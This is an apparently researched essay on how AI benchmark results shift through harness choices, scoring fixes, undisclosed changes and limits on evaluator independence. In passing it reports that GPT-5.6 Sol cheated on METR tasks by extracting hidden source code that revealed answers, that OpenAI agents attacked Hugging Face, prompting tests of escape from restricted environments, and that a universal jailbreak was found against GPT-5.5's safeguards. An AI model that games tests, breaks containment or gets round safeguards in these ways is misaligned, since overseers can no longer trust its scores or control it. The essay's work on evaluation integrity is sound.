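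Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others put it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". The scores remain comparable if the test is the same, but a reader who looks only at the headings could miss that two developers are reporting the same benchmark.

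Some of this variety is harmless, because the releases included image, audio and video models, which need different tests from text models, and a benchmark published late in the year had little time to appear twice. The study covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the selection is becoming less stable. Its finding that no highlighted benchmark addressed safety also needs careful interpretation, because Baack and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers usually put safety results.

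*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes system cards and follows developers over several years. Its researchers scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven topics, from bias to the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for these topics, so a study that ignored them would have been left out, while a developer's report that ignored them was scored zero.

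The decline within individual companies is harder to attribute to a changing mix of developers. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. The study found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the mix of developers also changed. Bias reporting followed a less regular trend and rose in the last quarter of the study.

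The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, and some were candid about the reasons. One said that the political climate had led their organisation to downplay bias. Another said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews are too few to show how common such motives are, and some interviewees gave more innocent explanations, such as a lack of staff or of meaningful tests. Those explanations are more plausible for privacy than for environmental costs, which several developers had reported before.

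### Necessary change and selective change

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI introduced the difficult conversations in the GPT-5.5 Instant card because models had come close to the maximum score on its earlier safety tests, which could no longer distinguish between them. Developers also need new tests for new risks that the old ones would miss. Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

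But these reasons justify different kinds of change. A new risk is a reason to add a test, which leaves the older results intact. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its existing safety framework. A nearly perfect score is a reason to introduce a harder test, though the developer can usually still run the old one, if only to check that the new model hasn't become worse. Faulty items are the strongest reason for removal, but a developer can still recalculate earlier scores. Cost is also a reason to drop a test, but it is less convincing for an automated test than for one that needs human experts.

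The same freedom allows a developer to choose favourable results. Suppose a developer runs an old model and an equally good new one on 20 tests. By chance, the new model will score higher on about ten. If the developer reports only those ten, the new model appears to have improved on every test, even though each published number is accurate. A marketing team that asks for the most impressive results will produce the same selection, even if nobody intends to mislead.

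Developers can also leave out information that readers need to judge a score. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of Anthropic's earlier cards. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects skill or memorised test material. Anthropic still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did.

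The most direct evidence of selection would be the new model's scores on the tests that the developer dropped. If the model did about as well on those as on the tests that stayed, dropping them made little difference to the overall picture, but if it did consistently worse, the published results are misleading, whatever the developer intended. Outsiders can run the dropped tests when both the old benchmark and the new model are public, but not when the test is private, as with OpenAI's conversations.

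Knowing when a developer decided to drop a test would help to establish its intent. A developer that announces the decision before training its next model cannot have based it on that model's score. A decision made after the results came in could still be honest, but the developer would need to show that its reason didn't depend on them. It could do this by applying the same reason consistently, including to tests on which its models do well.

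Public evidence does not settle why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Its five criteria also moved nuclear threats and parts of model autonomy off the tracked list, which suggests that it did not write them just to remove persuasion. But OpenAI adopted the criteria after its models' persuasion ratings had risen, and it published no persuasion scores under the new framework. Internal records of when it drafted the criteria, and of any persuasion tests it continued to run, could settle most of the question. An outside test of its models from before and after April 2025 could show whether they became more persuasive, but not why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

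## How test conditions and scoring change

Scores published under the same benchmark name may not be comparable if someone has changed the harness, the scoring rule, the faulty items or the statistical analysis behind the headline score. Evaluators can correct for some of these changes by recalculating old scores from stored results. Other changes require rerunning the old models, which evaluators often do only in part.

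### Two harnesses for one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same "semi-private" games, which it does not release to the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

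The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps the private reasoning behind its earlier moves, and the software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. On the benchmark's public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

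The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, but did not say which harness was used for the other two models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% spread widely, and TNW admitted that it had published the two figures without the caveat about harnesses.

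Astra's run with the Standard harness serves as a bridge run, so the apparent gain of 92.1 points can be split. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points, and replacing the harness accounts for the other 37.2, or about 40% of the total. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't include a score for Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, and OpenAI's rerun of Sol used the public games, so the like-for-like gain with that harness is unknown. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows which harness produced each result.

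Epoch AI reports a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. It says that switching the harness (which it calls a scaffold) changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Either change could hide or create a lead of several points over a rival. Sometimes the set of problems changes too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that scored 70% on those 477 would score about 67% on the full benchmark if it failed the other 23.

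The harness matters much less when a model only has to answer a question than when it works as a coding agent, so harness differences are a much weaker reason to doubt comparisons of question-answering scores. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated the test with nothing changed. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to the ones it obtained independently.

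### Three time horizons for one model

METR reports a model's skill at software tasks as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on most of the tasks, estimates the rest, and has the model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve, which can be written as:

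p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

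| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but that isn't known. Counting it as a success credits the model with a task it avoided solving. Excluding the attempts removed all data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

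METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for just five of those. No task in the collection takes more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

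Sol's 11.3-hour figure is below that limit and follows the same rule as METR's earlier results, including the 12 hours it measured for Claude Opus 4.6. But this rule lowers a model's figure more the more often the model cheats, so some of the difference between the two may reflect Sol's greater tendency to cheat rather than weaker ability. METR gave no figures for older models under the other two rules, although it could probably calculate them from stored runs, since its reviewers check for cheating. It instead used Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

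Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions because of Anthropic's safeguards. Vals AI first let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and then counted the refusals as failures. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, while Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The higher GPQA score reflects the combined performance of two models. Counting refusals as failures shows what a user would get from Fable 5 alone, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

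### A new curve for old results

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves (a form of regularization) had made every model's curve slightly too shallow. According to METR (2026), this lengthened the 50% time horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it also made progress look somewhat slower.

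METR fits each model's curve separately from stored results, so it could refit all of them and restate the old figures without running any model again. The figures on METR's current page are comparable with each other, but a figure copied in February is not comparable with one from April.

The mistake led METR to examine its other choices, and some matter more than the mistake did. In one experiment, METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. METR also tried using the same slope for every model. This method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the current one, but it would put Opus 4.6 at only a little over 8 hours.

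Most of these alternative analyses give results within METR's confidence intervals, which are very wide, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Still, switching methods without recalculating the earlier points can change the apparent trend. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can check how a different analysis would affect the whole series.

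### Correcting the questions

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch built with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest part is called Tier 4. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June:

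| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Two of the remaining Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the other 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

Correcting a benchmark can change a model's score greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that the model scored 35.4% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 private problems. The same model scored about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A reader who saw the two scores under different model names would assume that the second model was far better at mathematics.

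The corrections probably account for most of this rise, but not all of it. Even if none of GPT-5.5's 17 solved problems was removed, and it solved all 12 corrected problems after failing them all before, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%. A score of about 75% requires at least one more solved problem, which must have come from chance or from different test settings.

Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath online. In posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it said it had also calculated new scores for a selection of notable older models. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Models outside the selection have only their old scores, which readers can't convert into new ones.

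Correcting a benchmark takes more work when the error is in a question than when it is in the scoring software. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one correction of each kind in January 2026. Epoch fixed the scoring error by regrading stored answers, but models had to attempt the faulty question again after it was corrected. To save money, Epoch reran that question only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This was sensible, since a weaker model could have missed out on at most about two percentage points.

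Two months earlier, Epoch had made a change that was harder to undo. It let models use ten times as many tokens on each problem, because they were increasingly running out, but it reran only some recent, high-performing models. The older models' scores therefore came from the lower limit. If that limit lowered any of their scores, part of the newer models' lead came from the larger allowance.

### Equal terms or best performance

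ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a consistent comparison across developers and believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Epoch gives another reason for a fixed harness. If testers customise the harness for each model, they may end up tuning it to the test, and direct comparisons become difficult.

OpenAI objects that a generic harness can switch off features a model was trained to rely on. The argument is reasonable, since OpenAI uses both of its preferred settings in its own products. But the company looked for a fault in the harness because its model's scores were surprisingly low. Developers have less reason to investigate surprisingly high scores, so tailoring the harness can inflate results even if every adjustment is justified.

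Some safety questions still require a tailored harness, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best. Two testers can get very different results for the same model. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests but 11% in Epoch's, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different subset of the problems. In a test of weapons capabilities, the lower score could have made the model seem safer than it was.

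Measuring models' progress over time requires a fixed harness. If a model and the harness tailored to it both improve between two tests, the scores show how much more capable the whole system has become, but not how much of the improvement came from the model. This partly applies to METR's time horizons. METR chooses a harness for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so some of the growth in its results may come from better harnesses. This approach is suitable for tracking what people can do with AI over time, but less suitable for measuring progress in the models themselves.

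The measured improvement from one model to the next sometimes depends heavily on whether the test includes a product's usual protections. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported its internal test of safe computer use both with a generic harness and with Auto-review, a protection it normally supplies to users of its coding tool. Without Auto-review, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. With it, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. These figures differ from the 18.8% and 3.4% that Tom's Hardware reported, perhaps because of different settings. The first comparison suggests a great improvement in the model's own behaviour, while the second suggests a much smaller change for users who already had the protection. Both are useful, but comparing Sol without Auto-review (22.0%) to Astra with it (1.8%) would mix the effect of the new model with that of the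 protection.

The cost of reporting both kinds of result is modest for a large developer. At maximum reasoning effort, ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter, or about $43,000 together. Running both harnesses at all six effort levels cost about $359,000. Staff time may be a greater obstacle for a small evaluator. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a typical evaluation, which includes setting up the harness, repairing broken tasks and checking about 1,000 runs for cheating. Adding a second harness would mean repeating much of that work.

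Using the tailored results to show progress as well costs more, because the previous model then needs a run with a harness that suits it. An evaluator with limited funds could run every new model with the fixed harness and add the tailored one when a higher score might change a safety decision. The evaluator would also eventually have to replace the fixed harness, as models come to depend on features it lacks, and do a bridge run at that point.

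## What makes a change silent

A silent change is a change to an evaluation that affects how its results compare with earlier ones and that the evaluator does not disclose with the results. METR and Epoch AI announced their corrections to the time-horizon curve and to FrontierMath, so those changes were not silent, and a careful reader knew not to mix old figures with new ones. Rewording a prompt would not count as a silent change if it moved no scores. A change mentioned only in a separate document a year later would still be silent, because most readers of the results would never see that document.

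A silent update is an undisclosed change to the deployed AI system rather than to the test. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in a published test. If the developer tests the next model on easier requests and reports 97% without mentioning the swap, that is a silent change, and the two-point gain means little. If the developer instead loosens a filter on the deployed chatbot a week after the test without disclosing it, that is a silent update, and the 95% was accurate but no longer describes the system people use.

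OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the later card for GPT-5.5 Instant give scores for the latest versions of older models. When one of these scores differs from the one published at the model's launch, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI updated the model, changed the test or got a different result by chance.

### Four grades of disclosure

| Grade | What the developer does | What a reader can learn |
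|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces the change and publishes a bridge run | How much of the difference comes from the test |
| 2 | Announces the change without a bridge run | That the results are not comparable, but not by how much |
| 3 | Doesn't announce the change but leaves traces of it in public documents | That something changed, if somebody compares the documents |
| 4 | Doesn't announce the change and leaves no public trace | Nothing, without help from an insider |

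Only grade 3 and grade 4 changes are silent. The grades measure disclosure, so a grade 1 change may affect scores far more than a grade 4 change.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI made a grade 1 change to HealthBench, its test of health advice. Long answers can earn more points on this test even when the extra length doesn't help the user. OpenAI began deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and rescored four older models under the new rule. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, fell from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.5, whose answers were much shorter, fell only from 58.4 to 56.5. A reader who compared GPT-5.1's unadjusted score with GPT-5.5's adjusted one would see a decline of 7.7 points, but under the new rule GPT-5.5 is ahead by 5.6.

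The same card contains a grade 2 change. OpenAI dropped two image tests, on illicit behaviour and attack planning, and explained that other tests already covered those harms. Readers know both series ended but not how GPT-5.5 would have scored. A developer can also announce such a change in advance. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results for a set of safety prompts on which its models scored almost perfectly. Early notice makes it harder to suspect that a later model's poor score prompted the decision.

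Nobody outside a developer can identify a grade 4 change while it remains one, so this example is hypothetical. OpenAI marks many of its safety tests with an autograder, a program that judges the model's answers. If OpenAI made the autograder stricter but kept the prompts private and the test's name the same, scores would fall from one system card to the next for no visible reason. If OpenAI also rescored the older models in the new card, comparisons within that card would be valid, but comparisons with earlier cards would not.

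### The changing scores in the Astra announcement

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes for Fortune from snapshots in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. Five metrics had changed by about 5:20 p.m., and some had changed again by the time the article appeared the next evening. The largest changes were these, in percent:

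| Test | Model | First version | Republished version | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

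A few problems account for the changes in the FrontierMath scores. If OpenAI used the usual 41 private problems, Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems, while Astra solved 40 each time. Astra's lead grew from four problems to eight, then fell to six.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the harness, the run and the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model). It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise could explain Sol's change on FrontierMath, which amounts to one problem, but it is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points. Even with noise, a published number changes only when somebody replaces one result with another. OpenAI gave a more specific reason for the change on ExploitBench, a hacking test. It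 said the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy for Sol, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%.

The hallucination rates of both OpenAI models fell by two or three points and later went back up together. This suggests a change in the test conditions or scoring, rather than a lucky run for Astra. For a few hours, Astra's rate appeared to be about a fifth of Sol's instead of about a third.

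Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly and that higher scores help its marketing. They also noted that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. But some of the changes were unfavourable to Astra. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points on the professional version of HealthBench. Overall, the changes fit hurried corrections at least as well as a search for flattering numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said he wasn't surprised, because checkpoints, harnesses and grading are typically still changing in the final days before a launch.

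On the four-grade scale, the ExploitBench change is the clearest case of grade 3, because OpenAI used a different reasoning level and readers could find out only by comparing snapshots of the page. The other changes may have been new test conditions, new runs or corrected mistakes, and the snapshots alone can't show which. These comparisons were possible only because the Internet Archive happened to save the page several times that afternoon. According to Forlini, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published version, a change the public had no way to see. Chen would like companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. If OpenAI had done so, these changes would have been grade 2 at worst.

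### The model tested and the model released

A developer can publish misleading results without changing a test if it tests one version of a model and releases another. OpenAI (2024) published the system card for o1 on 5 December 2024, the day it released the model. In the card, OpenAI warned that exact figures for the production model might vary slightly, but it didn't name the versions it had tested.

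Readers suspected a problem because o1 scored worse than its preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which didn't follow instructions as well. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that he asked OpenAI on 11 December which results described the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

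On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card that named two checkpoints. OpenAI had run its own safety evaluations on the released version, but the external red teaming (attacks by outside testers) and the tests for dangerous capabilities had used a "near-final" one. Mowshowitz's title was too sweeping, because he had assumed that the tests of disallowed content also used the earlier checkpoint. He was right about the tests that mattered most for the decision to release. A model that follows instructions poorly tends to score lower on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's policy at the time allowed deployment only if the rating was low enough.

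The added section raised the disclosure from grade 4, or grade 3 for anyone who had seen roon's posts, to grade 2. The section was easy to miss because the top of the web page still gave 5 December as the date of the last update. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card didn't cover. OpenAI handled its next reasoning model better, identifying both checkpoints in the *o3-mini System Card* and specifying which results came from the earlier one.

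Evaluation results for one version of a model may not apply to a later version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network that no model had completed before. AISI warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. OpenAI considered o1's earlier results still applicable because the later improvements were incremental and the base model was the same. That may have been true of o1, but it isn't safe to assume in general.

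Safeguards can also change between the test and the release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the model's protections against hacking requests. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

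Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI did offer some further evidence, reporting that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers. But blocking known attacks doesn't show that another six hours of expert work would fail to find a new one. OpenAI described both the jailbreak and the failed verification in the system card, so it wasn't silent about the problem, and readers know exactly which result is missing.

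### Tracing a deployed model to its evaluation

The o1 and GPT-5.5 problems arose before or at launch, but a developer can keep changing a model's instructions, filters and parameters afterwards. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could tell if a published evaluation still describes the system on offer. They call the links needed to establish this a chain of custody, after the records police keep to show that nobody has swapped a piece of evidence.

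They scored nine developers that sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software use a model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard had 29 questions in seven groups, covering topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and deployed versions. They also used four separate questions to assess the documentation of seven hosts, companies that run models for customers, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

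One rater scored the developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether the rater had treated similar cases alike. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, and their scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

The total conceals a sharp contrast between publishing results and linking them to a product:

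| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in a change log | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Customers could request a dated version of GPT-5 called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's system card covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and doesn't specify which dated version produced the safety results. With other names, customers can receive a different model without asking for one. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Chatbots are even more opaque, since none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

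Hosts can also change how a model behaves. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Rounding a model's parameters to save memory can also affect behaviour, but only Together AI disclosed how coarsely it does this. Replicate gives each deployed version a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can record the code during a test and check it later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that tying an evaluation to a fixed version is technically feasible.

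The zero in the last row of the table depends on a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because outsiders cannot verify that the parameters, instructions and filters in use match the ones Anthropic tested. Anthropic uses fixed version names and stated that it ran its Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released version, although some of the dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. A reader who trusts Anthropic can therefore connect most of those results to the product. The standard is reasonable for an auditor, but a developer could fail it without making a silent update.

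The study has other limits. A second person checked the evidence but didn't score the developers independently, so how much two raters would disagree is unknown. A zero means that the rater found no public evidence of a practice, but the developer might still follow it internally. Most importantly, the scorecard measures whether outsiders could detect silent updates, not how often they happen. Of the six developers (out of nine) counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five have clauses against building competing products, and they could plausibly apply those clauses to a benchmark.

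### When an update should trigger disclosure

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability:** the update moves scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous capability. The developer must then evaluate the system again in full.
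- **Behavioural drift:** the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The developer must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the developer modifies a part of the deployed system, such as its instructions, filters, tools or computing budget. The developer must log the change publicly within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows without testing when it has edited a filter. It would probably also produce the most entries, many of them trivial. The capability trigger is more selective but, like OpenAI's rule for incremental updates, may require a developer to run tests to find out whether it applies. Outsiders could check for drift by sending the same prompts every week, if the terms of service allow it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also ask for legal protection for good-faith benchmarking.

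They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a developer could tune its system to stay stable on the reference prompts while its behavior drifts on others. Rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The triggers would have covered the improved o1 of 17 December, because OpenAI had already released the model. They would not have covered GPT-5.5's safeguards, which changed before launch, or the Astra scores, where the published results changed. Because a rule for silent updates would miss these cases, it can't replace a rule for silent changes.

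### Reasons to keep a change quiet

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. A biology test may contain questions that would help someone make a weapon, and a full description of a jailbreak would let others use it. Published questions can also end up in training data, which is why Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation keep private most or all of the items used for their headline scores.

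These reasons apply to the contents of a test, but rarely to the fact that it changed. Suppose a developer reports that it replaced 30 of the 120 questions in a biology test, and that the previous model scores 70% on the old version and 64% on the new one. This gives an attacker nothing useful and nobody can train a model on it, but it lets readers interpret the next model's score. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but did not explain how it worked.

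Concern about gaming is an even weaker reason to hide a change when the developer runs the test. A developer that writes its own questions already knows them, so hiding a change from the public doesn't stop it from training on them. An outside evaluator has more reason to keep details from the developer, but it can still say that it rotates its questions without revealing which ones it replaced.

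Safeguards are the main exception to prompt disclosure. If a developer announces that it has just loosened a filter, or that a filter has failed, attackers know when to try again. A short delay is reasonable while the developer repairs the fault, as software companies often fix a security flaw before disclosing it. The developer could still record the date of the change privately and publish it afterwards, so that evaluators could work out which results came from the weakened system.

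Cost and flexibility are weaker reasons for a developer to stay silent about a change. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their triggers because of the compliance work, the exposure to audits and the loss of freedom to adjust a product quickly. A bridge run can be expensive, and a developer may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the money. The developer can still meet grade 2, since adding a sentence to report that the test has changed takes almost no effort.

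## What independence requires

Independence means the developer has no influence over what the evaluator tests, how it tests, or what it publishes. A developer that runs its own tests decides whether to tell readers when those tests change. An outside evaluator could report the change, but only if the developer can't prevent this and the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Not every test needs an independent evaluator. In *Independent Evaluations*, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, observed that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, and that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

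### Five parts that can come apart

Older fields don't treat independence as a single property. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the evaluation departments of international development banks, has a template for assessing it. The template has separate entries for the evaluation unit's funds, for whether anyone outside can overrule its judgements, and for who hires, fires and pays its head and staff. For AI evaluations, a similar division has five parts:

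| Part | The evaluator is independent if |
|---|---|
| Money | the developer doesn't pay it, fund it or own shares in it |
| Organisational control | the developer can't direct what it tests or how |
| Personnel | the people doing the work have no jobs, shares or close relationships at the developer |
| Access | it can get the model, information, computing power and time it needs without having to please the developer |
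| Publication | it decides what to publish, and when |

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. UMass Chan Medical School charges applicants to assess their clinical AI systems, but according to its *Independence and Safeguards*, the fee doesn't depend on a favourable finding. The assessors fix the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any of the system's answers, and the applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings.

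In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR doesn't take payment for such reviews, and Anthropic gave it unusually deep access, including to an unredacted internal critique of the report and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers have to trust its judgement of them.

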